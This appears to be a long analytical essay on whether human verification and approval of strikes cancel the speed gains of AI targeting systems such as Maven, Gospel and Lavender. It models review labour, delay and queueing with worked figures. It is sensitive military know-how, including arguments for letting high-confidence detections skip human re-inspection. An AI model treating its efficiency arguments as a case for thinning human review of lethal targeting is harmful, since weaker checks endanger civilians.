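# Whether human approval checks cancel the military value of AI target generation

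## AI target generation and the human checks before a strike

AI target generation is the use of artificial intelligence to find possible targets in intelligence data and propose them for attack. The United States and Israel both use it in war, and both still have people check the proposals and approve the strikes. Some officers and researchers hold that careful checking eliminates the speed that makes the software useful. Others reply that the software saves time mainly in finding and documenting targets, so a check near the end removes little of the benefit.

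The Maven Smart System, built largely by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for AI target generation. It puts feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or missile could hit them. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

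Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other sites as targets, while Lavender deals with people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender as a database that scores individuals on such things as phone patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, then ranks them by how likely they are to pose a threat. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel's military, the IDF, denies that either system selects targets by itself and calls both of them tools for cross-referencing intelligence. An intelligence official cited in the NZ Herald said an officer must sign off on any recommendation.

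Maven also has no algorithm that turns raw data into a final, approved target, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. So in both countries a person formally decides. It is harder to establish how much that person does before deciding, and the commentary describes the degree of human oversight in the 2026 US strikes on Iran as unclear.

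### One target, from raw data to nomination

The steps below follow US doctrine, using the example of a building that may hold an armed group's weapons. In practice, staffs often carry out several steps at once.

The first step is to collect data. Drones film the street, satellites photograph it and other sensors pick up phone calls, which together produce more material than anyone could watch and read. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven drew on 179 separate data sources at US Central Command in 2024.

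Software therefore does most of the detection. Computer-vision models scan the images and draw a yellow box around anything they recognise, such as a truck, and analysts remain responsible for confirming the label. Each detection can carry a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff explain that the last stage of the neural network produces the score by rescaling its raw outputs so that they read as probabilities, one for each class of object. The score's reliability depends on how closely the new image resembles the training images. A model trained on summer images of vehicles in the open is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden vehicles in winter.

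Identification is harder because analysts often cannot see what is under a roof. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* acknowledges that a target's function is often impossible to observe directly, and that analysts may have to rely on inference and even speculation. For the weapons store, the evidence might be trucks that arrive only at night, or a phone that was also detected at a known depot. Software is good at finding links like these, but an analyst then has to judge whether they point to a weapons store or to a wholesaler that takes deliveries at night.

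Analysts next record the building's coordinates and, for a precision weapon, measure an exact aimpoint in three dimensions. They also compile a target folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives the example of a folder holding the evidence that a building is an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. That manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), requires the folder to cover what the building does for the enemy, what the enemy would lose without it, how long a recovery would take, which civilian sites stand nearby and where each piece of information came from. Software vendors now advertise language models for drafting reports and briefings, so machines may also do some of this writing.

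All the work so far, from finding the building to documenting it, is target development. It leads to a nomination, which is a proposed target put forward for approval by a person or by software. (US staffs use the word twice: once when somebody proposes the building for development, and again when a command picks it from the list of cleared targets for an actual attack.)

### Verification is one thing and approval another

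Verification means checking that a nominated target matches its description in the target folder and that forces may lawfully attack it. US staffs split this work into two jobs.

Intelligence agencies do the first check, called vetting. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency each vote on whether the target folder describes the building correctly. They can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. Under the 2016 standards, they normally have 10 working days to answer, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency, and a command should send them only about 20 targets at a time.

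The standards include a sample folder for an invented target that illustrates the purpose of the vote. Two agencies concur and one abstains. The fourth asks for an "Unidentified Area" to be relabelled "Recreation Area" and for the estimate of civilian harm to take account of the change. This small correction could well change the choice of weapon or the hour of the attack.

The 2016 standards allow commanders to skip vetting but strongly warn against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) treated vetting as optional, for use where there is a high risk of misdescribing the target or where civilians may also use the target. The stated reason was that vetting everything strains the agencies and takes attention away from the risky cases. A suspected weapons store on a shopping street would qualify for vetting, while a tank in an open field probably would not.

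The second job is validation. A legal adviser reviews the building against the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when and how forces may use force) and makes a recommendation. A designated senior officer then decides whether the building is a valid target. Validation happens when the building goes on a planning list and again when it goes on a list for attack. If the intelligence is older than a set limit, the building comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again.

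Trained and certified staff also estimate the civilian harm that a particular weapon would cause at a particular aimpoint. The sample folders specify the warhead and fuze and give separate figures for day and night. AI tools can help with the estimate, according to the RUSI researchers. However, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding on a strike from a casualty figure alone, and if the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the defence secretary or the president must decide.

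Approval is an authorised person's decision that forces may strike a target. Verification checks a fact, such as whether a building holds weapons, while approval is a judgement about what to do. A commander may accept that a building is a weapons store and still decide not to strike it, because intercepting phone calls from inside is worth more than destroying the rockets. A commander may also approve a strike on a building that nobody has examined properly.

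Signing off on a strike takes seconds, but finding out what is in the building can take days. People who disagree about how burdensome human approval is may be thinking of different steps. The term "approval safeguards" covers all the required checks between nomination and strike: verification, legal review, the estimate of civilian harm and the sign-off.

Maven can rank the aircraft and missiles available for a strike by distance, fuel and time to reach the target. A user picks one and orders the attack. The people carrying it out are supposed to check again before they fire. Under the instructions in one sample folder, the ground commander must confirm the target's identity and make sure no civilians are in the area. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage from new images, with some help from AI tools, and recommend a second strike if the first failed.

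### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much these checks reduce the military value of AI target generation depends heavily on when they happen. Deliberate targeting means planned strikes on known targets, which staffs usually prepare 24 to 96 hours ahead, according to Lowrance and colleagues. Dynamic targeting means strikes on targets that staffs find, or that change, during current operations, which leaves little time to prepare.

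Whether a strike is deliberate or dynamic depends on how far ahead it is planned, and the U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to treat the distinction as one between fixed and moving targets. If analysts have watched a weapons store for a month and put it in Thursday's plan, the strike is deliberate. If a drone crew sees men carrying rockets into a garage this afternoon and the command wants to hit it within the hour in case the rockets are moved, the strike is dynamic, even though the garage is a fixed target. A target that forces can strike only for a short time before it moves or hides is a fleeting target.

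Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the checking happens in the target step, when staff must validate the target, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon, keep friendly forces out of the way and get a decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can take a long time. The same general standards of diligence apply as in deliberate targeting, but the target folder may contain less information. It is complete enough once the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements for attacking.

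In a middle case, staffs can plan a strike on a target they expect to find later, such as a hidden missile launcher, and carry it out when the target appears. They do part of the checking while planning, before time is short.

A check may add no delay to a deliberate strike. If the aircraft is due on Thursday, six hours of verification on Tuesday does not delay the strike. Developing such a target can also take far longer than the check. A former targeting officer, writing for War on the Rocks, recalled spending several months developing one large strike on a group of bunkers. But for the garage, a six-hour check would probably mean no strike, or a strike on an empty garage.

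### Two positions and a separate question

The argument that human checks cancel the benefit of AI target generation is that people check targets more slowly than software finds them. GRIP (2025) reports that Yossi Sariel, a former commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, has called people the "human bottleneck" in identifying and validating targets. Lowrance and colleagues explain that software could scan the area around an enemy base in seconds and return thousands of possible targets. If an analyst must re-inspect each one, the targets form a queue, and the wait adds to the time between detection and strike.

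They propose letting detections skip re-inspection when the software's confidence is high and the commander has accepted the risk. A human would still make every final decision to fire, so the dispute is about the checks that come before it.

On the other side, *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) sets out the view of the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe Gospel and Lavender as "very preliminary" tools whose output is then studied by legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers. If that is right, checking the output cannot undo the labour the software has already saved in searching and compiling. CSIS analysts make a similar case for Maven. Staff used to transfer detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems, and joining those systems saves time whether or not a person then examines the result closely.

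The two sides also disagree about how much checking takes place. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* summarises media accounts in which the human analyst merely confirms Gospel's target before it goes to the commander, a much smaller role than Mimran and Dahan describe. Such a short check would delay a strike very little, but it might not catch many errors.

Whether the checks should be less strict in some wars than in others is a separate question. A peer war is a high-intensity war against a state of similar strength, which US doctrine calls large-scale combat operations. A counterinsurgency is a war against armed groups living among a population whose support matters to the outcome. Lowrance and colleagues note that in counterinsurgency, targets appeared rarely and could take weeks or months to develop. They expect a peer war to bring thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles and weapons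 that threaten one's own troops. They also expect more targeting to be dynamic, because a mobile launcher will often have moved since the plan was made.

US doctrine already allows some variation in checks between kinds of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that in a major campaign, a commander may accept more risk to civilians in order to hit enemy weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the same risk may call for slower and more detailed coordination. The law of war requires verification in both, to the extent feasible. People's views on whether to loosen checks in a peer war need not depend on how much they think the checks reduce military value.

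### Four meanings of military value

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "value". It can mean more strikes, as when commentators cite the 1,000 or more targets that US forces hit with Maven's help on the first day of the war in Iran. It can also mean less time from detection to impact. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, lists time as the most compelling measure of AI in targeting. Or it can mean fewer staff for the same output, as in the much-quoted comparison of a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people with an earlier one of more than 2,000.

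The fourth meaning is better-chosen targets. The Israeli military appealed to this meaning when it said, in a statement quoted by the NZ Herald, that its tools had raised accuracy and reduced harm to civilians. It is also the hardest to measure. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a target matters only as far as hitting it helps achieve the commander's objectives. By that standard, a thousand strikes on unimportant buildings are worth very little. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the same objection to automated targeting in general, arguing that a model of war built on efficiency can obscure whether the strikes work.

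The same check can count as a loss when measured by the number of strikes and a gain when measured by what the strikes achieve. Suppose again that an analyst spends six hours checking the suspected weapons store two days before a planned attack and finds that it is a wholesaler. The check has used six hours of staff time and reduced the day's strikes by one. It has not delayed any other strike, unless another target was waiting for the same analyst. It has also saved a bomb that would have done the enemy no harm.

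## What AI saves: the labour of finding and documenting targets

Whether six hours is a long time to check a building depends partly on how much work went into finding and documenting it. The published figures mostly support the view that AI saves far more labour than human checks require. However, nearly all these figures come from people who built, sell, use or command the systems, and very few separate the time spent developing a target from the time spent approving it.

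### Officer-days per target

Tal Mimran, one of the two Israeli academics who call Gospel a preliminary tool, has taken part in deliberations on whether to strike proposed targets. In AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*, he estimated that Gospel provides around 200 targets in 7 to 10 days, and that a team of 20 to 30 intelligence officers would need about 300 days to produce as many.

On these numbers, 20 to 30 officers working for 300 days put in 6,000 to 9,000 officer-days to produce 200 targets, or roughly 30 to 45 officer-days for each target developed by hand. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spend an hour reviewing a target that Gospel proposed. Their three hours come to about 0.4 officer-days, or roughly 1% of the labour saved. Even if developing a target by hand takes only 30 officer-days, the review would have to be 80 times longer to cancel the saving.

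This sum assumes that Gospel's targets take no other labour, which overstates the saving. Mimran gives no staffing figure for the AI-assisted process, but the Israeli targeting directorate that runs it has hundreds of soldiers and analysts, according to RUSI. If 200 of them worked for ten days on those 200 targets, each target would still take 10 officer-days. The saving would fall to between 20 and 35 officer-days, and the review would use up 1% to 2% of it.

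Gospel's 200 targets are also only suggestions, whereas the officers' 200 were presumably finished. According to the NZ Herald, an analyst vets each suggestion and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". If analysts rejected half of them, the review would take twice as much labour per usable target, which is still a small share of the labour saved.

Mimran's numbers have varied. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports his estimate that 20 officers might produce only 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, or 60 to 120 officer-days per target. He seems to be speaking from experience, not records. Other Israeli figures differ by far more. Two are from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, and appeared in JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’* (2022) and in The Jewish Press (2024). Another is from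 The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), which draws on a briefing at the target bank's headquarters.

| Source of the figure | Before AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved targets, The Jerusalem Post | 10 in 10 days | about 100 in 10 days | 10-fold |
| Kochavi in 2022, JNS | a year's targets | the same number in a month | 12-fold |
| Mimran, AFCEA | 200 in 300 days | 200 in 7 to 10 days | 30- to 43-fold |
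| Mimran, Brumfiel | 50 to 100 in 300 days | about 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50- to 120-fold |
| Kochavi on the 2021 Gaza conflict, The Jewish Press | 50 a year | 100 a day | 730-fold |

The 730-fold increase compares an ordinary year with a few days of war, when rocket crews give away their positions by firing. It also measures the output of the whole directorate. Israel struck about 1,500 targets in Gaza in the 2021 conflict, and only around 200 of them came from Gospel, according to Brumfiel.

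The Jerusalem Post's figure is the most useful for judging human checks because it counts targets that the unit both found and approved. Approved targets rose tenfold, so approval cannot have cancelled the benefit. The increase is smaller than either of Mimran's. Checks may have held back part of the gain, but different starting points could also explain the difference. It is also unclear whether reviewers still checked each target as carefully as before.

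When developing a target takes less labour, staffs also pursue different targets. Before 2019, the Israeli unit could search thoroughly only for top-tier targets. According to the Jerusalem Post, it can now follow up a vague report that a low-ranking fighter is somewhere near a small "green and orange wall". Nobody would have spent 40 officer-days looking for this man by hand, so counting those days as saved would be misleading. The benefit is the value of striking him minus the labour still needed to find him. If striking him has little value, an hour's review takes away more than 1% of the benefit.

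### The 20-person targeting cell

The best-known American figure measures the saving in people rather than days. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Probasco describes the older cell as widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

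Probasco does not define the "performance" that the corps matched, which could mean the number of targets, the speed of handling them or the accuracy of the results. The evidence came from interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors who had worked on Maven, and from watching one exercise in June 2023. Most interviewees had reasons to think well of the system.

The 2003 cell also supported a real invasion, while the corps reached its result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. In the first exercise, in 2020, the target was an inflatable tank in the open on a US base, so staff did not have to check whether it was really a civilian site, such as a wholesaler's shop. An exercise like this is a fair test of how fast staff can find targets and pass them along, but it probably leaves out much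 of the work of verifying them.

In the same exercises, a "digital target pass" carried data about the tank to a Marine missile system. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, as saying that this step took 743 minutes in 2020 and now takes less than one. Cutting twelve hours from the pass is a large gain, and a human check elsewhere in the process would not undo it.

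AI saves labour in approving targets as well as in developing them. Probasco lists seeking and granting permission among the steps that staff had to do by hand without Maven, which now routes a strike request through the chain of command. Software can shorten this paperwork while leaving the commander as much time as before to think about the decision.

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) date the 20-person result to 2022 and repeat it as proof of what such software can do. In Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Chad Wahlquist of Palantir, which sells the software, also recalls seeing "stats" in which 20 people replaced 2,000 intelligence officers. These later mentions all seem to go back to the same exercises, so they add no new evidence.

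### Time spent gathering data

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, has offered an explanation for savings this large. In a March 2026 interview cited by CSIS, he said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analysing it. This is a loose estimate, and Cukor was describing the problem his own programme set out to solve.

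Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 97 for gathering data and 3 for analysis. If software did all the gathering instantly, the job would take 3 hours, about 33 times faster. Adding a 3-hour human check to both versions brings the manual job to 103 hours and the assisted one to 6, which is still about 17 times faster. Compared with the unchecked manual job, the check uses up 3 of the 97 hours saved, but it makes up half of the assisted job.

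Both sides of the argument can therefore use the same numbers. The check takes trivial labour compared with what AI has removed, but it is the obvious thing to cut next from the labour that remains. The first comparison is the right one for deciding whether AI target generation is worth having with the checks in place, and the second for deciding where to look for further savings.

Much of the work of gathering information was moving it between the eight or nine systems that Maven has since combined. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir event that going from a detection to a strike "literally took hours" when the project began, according to Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*.

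Connecting the systems also helps reviewers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that US air planners have mostly compiled their target lists in Excel and PowerPoint, with different commands holding different copies. If new information moves a building to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single shared record reduces this risk and saves reviewers from searching for the latest version.

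Colonel Rotem Beshi, who heads the Israeli military's AI integration unit, reported a similar gain in planning. He said a system for planning strikes on Iran cut data gathering from several days to hours, and sometimes minutes, according to All Israel News. Beshi was praising his own unit's work, but he at least identified the step that became faster.

### The pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran

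US forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 by 6 April. The CSIS analysts describe the first-day total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

The pace fell after that first day. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports a two-day total of just over 1,250, so the second day added perhaps 250. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the opening followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, so staff had time to develop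 and check most of them long before the first aircraft took off. The opening day is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI can develop a target. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, also cautions in an interview with Tech Policy Press that the 1,000 targets need not be the result of AI.

The following weeks are somewhat better evidence, because the stock of prepared targets must have been shrinking. Over the 38 days to 6 April, US forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day, or about 13,000 in all. Caine said roughly 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). The other 9,000 or so were deliberate targets, and checking them need not have delayed the strikes.

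Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Project Maven, gave Manson much higher numbers. According to Hvylya's summary, US forces went from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with large language models. GZERO Media (2026) describes the last two numbers as targets the system could process, not targets hit. This version is more plausible, since the average in Iran was under 500 a day. If the software can process 5,000, something else limited the strikes, whether aircraft, munitions, a lack of worthwhile targets, or approval. The published totals are not enough to determine which. GZERO Media adds that AI speeds up finding and locating targets, the steps before anyone authorises a strike. This fits the view that the gains are mainly in target development.

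Speaking for the Pentagon, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East command had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not say when either period starts or ends. Synchronising targeting normally means coordinating targets, weapons and units, so the second figure may include some approvals. A lawyer cannot read a target folder in seconds, so the first figure probably refers to searching or transferring data, unless the approval had already happened or amounted to a click.

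Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, made a similarly worded but narrower claim, which applies the time savings only to the work before a human decides what to shoot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote him as saying that AI tools can turn "processes" that took hours and sometimes days into seconds, and that humans will always make that decision.

Both men had an interest in presenting Maven favourably. Stanley heads the office responsible for it, and he ended his statement to Congress by saying that "significant" investments would be needed. Cooper was describing his own command's operations. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, credited technology and AI with making the campaign "substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor reported on Maven's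 performance in the war.

### Strikes and their effects

Almost all of these figures count targets found, processed or struck, not what the strikes achieved. The first day's total in Iran included a school in a former military building, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor. Iran said the attack killed 168 children. That strike adds as much to the total as one that destroys a missile launcher.

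Caine reported that ten days into the war, Iranian ballistic missile attacks were down 90% from the start and one-way drone attacks were down 83%, according to Fox. By the end, he said, strikes on 1,500 sites had destroyed around 80% of Iran's air defences. These results matter much more than a count of targets. But Caine was the most senior US officer, reporting on his own country's campaign, and the results reflect the aircraft, munitions and months of planning as well as the software. Nobody can compare them with the same campaign fought without AI.

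The strikes also did not make the Strait of Hormuz safe for shipping. In April, the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) announced that US forces had helped accomplish all of the president's goals and that Iran had agreed to work towards opening the strait. In late November, Rudaw was still reporting that tankers were hitting mines and that the shipping crisis there was deepening. If a shortage of targets was not the obstacle, generating them faster would not have helped, and slower checks would have done little harm.

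### Development time and approval time

No published figure shows how long the same targets took to develop and to approve, with and without AI, though a few come closer than the rest.

Colonel Uri, who heads the Israeli military's digital transformation unit, mentions the time for human review separately from the time for the AI-assisted work. Work that used to take hours now takes minutes, he said, "with a few more minutes for human review", according to Inquirer Technology's *Israel AI facilitates military operations*. He seems to be describing Fire Factory, which assigns targets to aircraft and schedules the raid. Fire Factory works with targets that the military has already approved, and people vet both the individual targets and the raid plans, according to The Japan Times (2023). So the few minutes probably cover a review of the plan, while the check on the target happens earlier and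 takes an unknown amount of time.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break down the US schedule for planning a day of air strikes into 12 hours for setting objectives, 24 for developing and nominating targets, 30 for choosing weapons and assigning aircraft, and 6 for writing and sending the orders. The target and weapons stages overlap by 12 hours, so the planning takes 60 hours. The orders go out 12 hours before the flying day begins, which brings the total to 72.

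If software made the 24-hour target stage instantaneous and nothing else changed, planners could start choosing weapons 12 hours earlier, and the cycle would shrink from 72 hours to 60. A very large saving in labour can produce a modest saving in time. However, these are planning times from doctrine, and the schedule has no separate stage for approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to speed up the later stages too, until writing the orders takes only as long as people need to review and approve them.

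The war against Islamic State provides the best evidence that approval can be slow. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, interviewed five US officers who had seen the process first-hand. One said staff waited weeks for the regional command to approve their choice of weapons. Another said targets passed through at least seven entities during vetting, and a third described separate offices repeating the same intelligence review and civilian-harm estimate. Intelligence was also short. Four of the five officers named it as a limiting factor, and the US envoy to the coalition said the challenge was "intelligence and target development". AI could have eased that shortage without shortening the wait for approval.

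Even this much vetting need not have taken much labour. If three people in each of seven offices spent an hour apiece on a target, that would total about 2.6 officer-days, or 6% to 9% of the 30 to 45 officer-days that Mimran's figures imply for developing a target by hand. Most of the weeks probably passed while the file waited for the next office to open it. Staff in Iraq eventually bypassed the official process with a procedure they called "Planned Dynamic", which could produce a strike in as little as three hours.

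## When a human check costs strikes: capacity, delay and fleeting targets

A check that takes very little labour can still cause forces to lose the chance to strike. In the war against Islamic State, a few hours of reviewing could hold up a target for weeks, while a mobile rocket launcher can drive away in minutes. The case against human checks is therefore stronger when it is about delay rather than labour. The strongest version rests on three claims: approval takes up most of the time that remains once software has sped up everything else, reviewers cannot keep up with the number of nominations, and mobile targets leave while people are still deciding. People who make this case often add that an enemy without such checks would act first.

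The calculations below are illustrative. They use round numbers to show how these costs behave, and real operations will differ.

### Sariel's human bottleneck

Yossi Sariel set out the argument in *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), which he wrote under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. The Guardian later identified him, as Sharma (2024) recounts in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*.

Sariel had in mind a war with Hezbollah, which kept more than 100,000 rockets in Lebanon, many of them among civilian homes. Hezbollah fired over 4,000 rockets in 33 days in 2006, and Sariel expected thousands a day in the next war. He asks readers to imagine that Israel had 80,000 targets ready before the fighting and could add 1,500 more each day. He estimates that preparing the 80,000 by hand would take thousands of intelligence staff several years. Within weeks or months of finding a target, they would no longer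 know whether it was still worth striking.

Sariel lists three bottlenecks: the human one in locating and approving targets, processing the data, and connecting intelligence staff with the units that fire. He thinks adding staff would not solve the problem, because no number of people could produce enough targets each day during a war.

He proposes a team of people and machines and does not suggest dropping approval. He writes that a machine cannot understand context and has no ethics, and he wants people and machines to reach "mutual decisions". But he does not say how long a person should spend on each decision. The 80,000 and 1,500 are hypothetical, so they are not evidence that approval was limiting Israel's strikes.

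An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, argues that human review defeats much of the purpose of using AI if reviewers redo the software's work, and loses much of its own purpose if they don't. The first claim holds only if checking a target takes about as long as finding it. Software may search a whole city to find one suspected weapons store, while the reviewer has to examine only that building. The second claim is about whether a quick check catches errors, not how long the check takes.

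### How delay limits the gain

Suppose that developing a target takes 40 hours and approving it takes 1. If AI makes development 100 times faster, development takes 24 minutes and the whole process falls from 41 hours to 1.4, which is about 29 times faster. Even if development took no time, the hour of approval would limit the gain to 41-fold.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If D is the development time, A is the approval time and s is the number of times faster that AI makes development, then:

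overall gain = (D + A) / (D/s + A)

Approval takes as long as it did before AI, but its share of the total time has risen from 2% to 71%. The check limits the gain from AI without cancelling it. Making development another ten times faster would save only 22 minutes, while halving the approval time would save 30.

All this assumes quick approval, but approval was often slow in the war against Islamic State. Beckett cites a US general, Lofgren, who said each target needed multiple days of coordination with other US agencies and the Iraqi government. The table changes only the approval time, keeping the 40 hours of development and the 100-fold improvement.

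| Approval time | Total before AI | Total with AI | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, as above | 41 hours | 1.4 hours | 29-fold |
| 3 hours, the fastest "Planned Dynamic" strikes in Iraq | 43 hours | 3.4 hours | 13-fold |
| 48 hours, the US deadline for urgent vetting | 88 hours | 48.4 hours | 1.8-fold |
| 72 hours, if Lofgren's "multiple days" means three | 112 hours | 72.4 hours | 1.5-fold |

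The three-hour figure covers the whole "Planned Dynamic" procedure, so it overstates the time for approval alone. In the last row, AI makes development 100 times faster but shortens the whole process by only about a third. The claim that approval cancels the speed of AI is close to right in this case, but much of the delay came from the number of organisations involved. According to Beckett, in the early part of the war a headquarters nearly 7,000 miles from Baghdad vetted the targets, and partner countries had their own vetting requirements.

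Exercises suggest that approval can be much faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that AI cut decision-making in the Scarlet Dragon exercises from as long as five hours to one. That hour seems to cover both identifying the target and choosing how to deal with it, so approval alone presumably took less. But staff in a simulated fight probably had no embassy or allied government to consult.

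A delay does not necessarily reduce the number of strikes either. If every target waits three days for approval, forces can strike Monday's targets on Thursday and Tuesday's on Friday, and the daily total stays the same. The total falls if targets become useless while they wait, or if reviewers complete fewer reviews each day than the force could use.

### How many reviewers it takes

If every nomination passes review, a simple rule gives the number of strikes a force can carry out:

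daily strikes = the smallest of nominations, completed reviews and available weapons

Suppose staff can nominate 100 targets a day by hand, reviewers can check 400, and there are enough aircraft and missiles for 300 strikes. The force carries out 100 strikes a day. If AI raises nominations to 1,000, strikes rise to 300. Aircraft and missiles are now the limit, so removing the human check would not add any strikes.

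If the force had weapons for 600 strikes a day, it would carry out 400, so the check would prevent 200. That is a large loss, but the force would still strike four times as many targets as it did before it had AI. The check would cancel the whole benefit only if reviewers could handle no more than the original 100 a day.

The number of reviewers a force needs depends on how long each review takes. At three person-hours per target, 1,000 nominations a day would take 3,000 person-hours, or 375 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The table applies the same three hours to some real and proposed target counts. The Iranian figure comes from *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), where Manson puts the total for the first ten days at about 6,000 targets.

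| Targets | Number a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| US strikes on Iran, average of the first ten days | 600 | 225 |
| Sariel's imagined wartime output | 1,500 | about 560 |
| Maven's reported capacity with language models | 5,000 | 1,875 |

A large military could realistically find a few hundred reviewers, since Israel's targeting directorate alone has hundreds of soldiers and analysts. Finding 1,875 would be much harder, and would return the staff to almost the size of the 2003 targeting cell whose work the XVIII Airborne Corps matched with 20 people.

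Targets found in peacetime are easier to handle because reviewers can start early. Checking Sariel's 80,000 targets would take 240,000 person-hours, which 100 reviewers could complete in 300 days. But the information gets old, and rechecking all 80,000 every month would take about 1,000 reviewers working every day.

### Why queues form before reviewers run out of time

A staff of 375 would be too small for 1,000 nominations a day, because it would have no spare time and targets do not arrive evenly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, gives an example from 2022, when the XVIII Airborne Corps was passing the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine. It passed 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. A staff that could review 70 a day would need almost four days to clear the busiest day's targets, even if no more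 arrived.

For one review team, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

mean wait = review time × ρ/(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy. The formula assumes that targets arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. If a review takes an hour on average and the team is busy half the time, the average wait is one hour. The wait rises to 4 hours at 80%, 9 hours at 90% and 99 hours at 99%. Once the team is busy all the time, the queue keeps growing.

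Delay is a strong argument against adding AI to an approval system that is already near capacity. Raising the load from 90% to 99% of capacity takes only 10% more nominations, but it makes the wait 11 times longer. If software doubled the nominations and nobody added reviewers, the queue would never clear. Staff would have to ignore some targets or review each one less carefully.

If a target must pass through seven offices, each of which takes an hour to review it and is busy 90% of the time, it spends 10 hours at each office, or 70 hours in all. Only 7 of those hours are review, and the other 63 are waiting. The total is close to the "multiple days" that Lofgren described, but the match could be a coincidence because it is unclear how busy the real offices were.

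Waits are much shorter with a large pool of reviewers. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations a day, suppose that three people spend an hour together on each target, around the clock. With 375 reviewers, about 42 teams would be on duty at any time, all of them constantly busy. Adding 42 people, or 11%, would raise the number of teams to about 46, each busy 90% of the time. If any free team could take the next target, the average wait would be less than 15 minutes, compared with nine hours for a single team that was equally busy.

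The pool works less well if some targets need a particular lawyer or an analyst who speaks a particular language. But the comparison suggests that a military with long queues might gain more from reorganising its reviewers than from cutting the time they spend on each target.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The US Army has set a goal that would put far more pressure on reviewers. Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, while Army Times describes the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, while 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds per decision.

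Nobody could examine a suspected weapons store in either time. At three person-hours per target, 1,000 full reviews an hour would require 3,000 people working at once, more than the 2003 cell had in total. However, Probasco describes the goal as including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. Rejecting a bus that the software has labelled as a missile launcher might take a few seconds.

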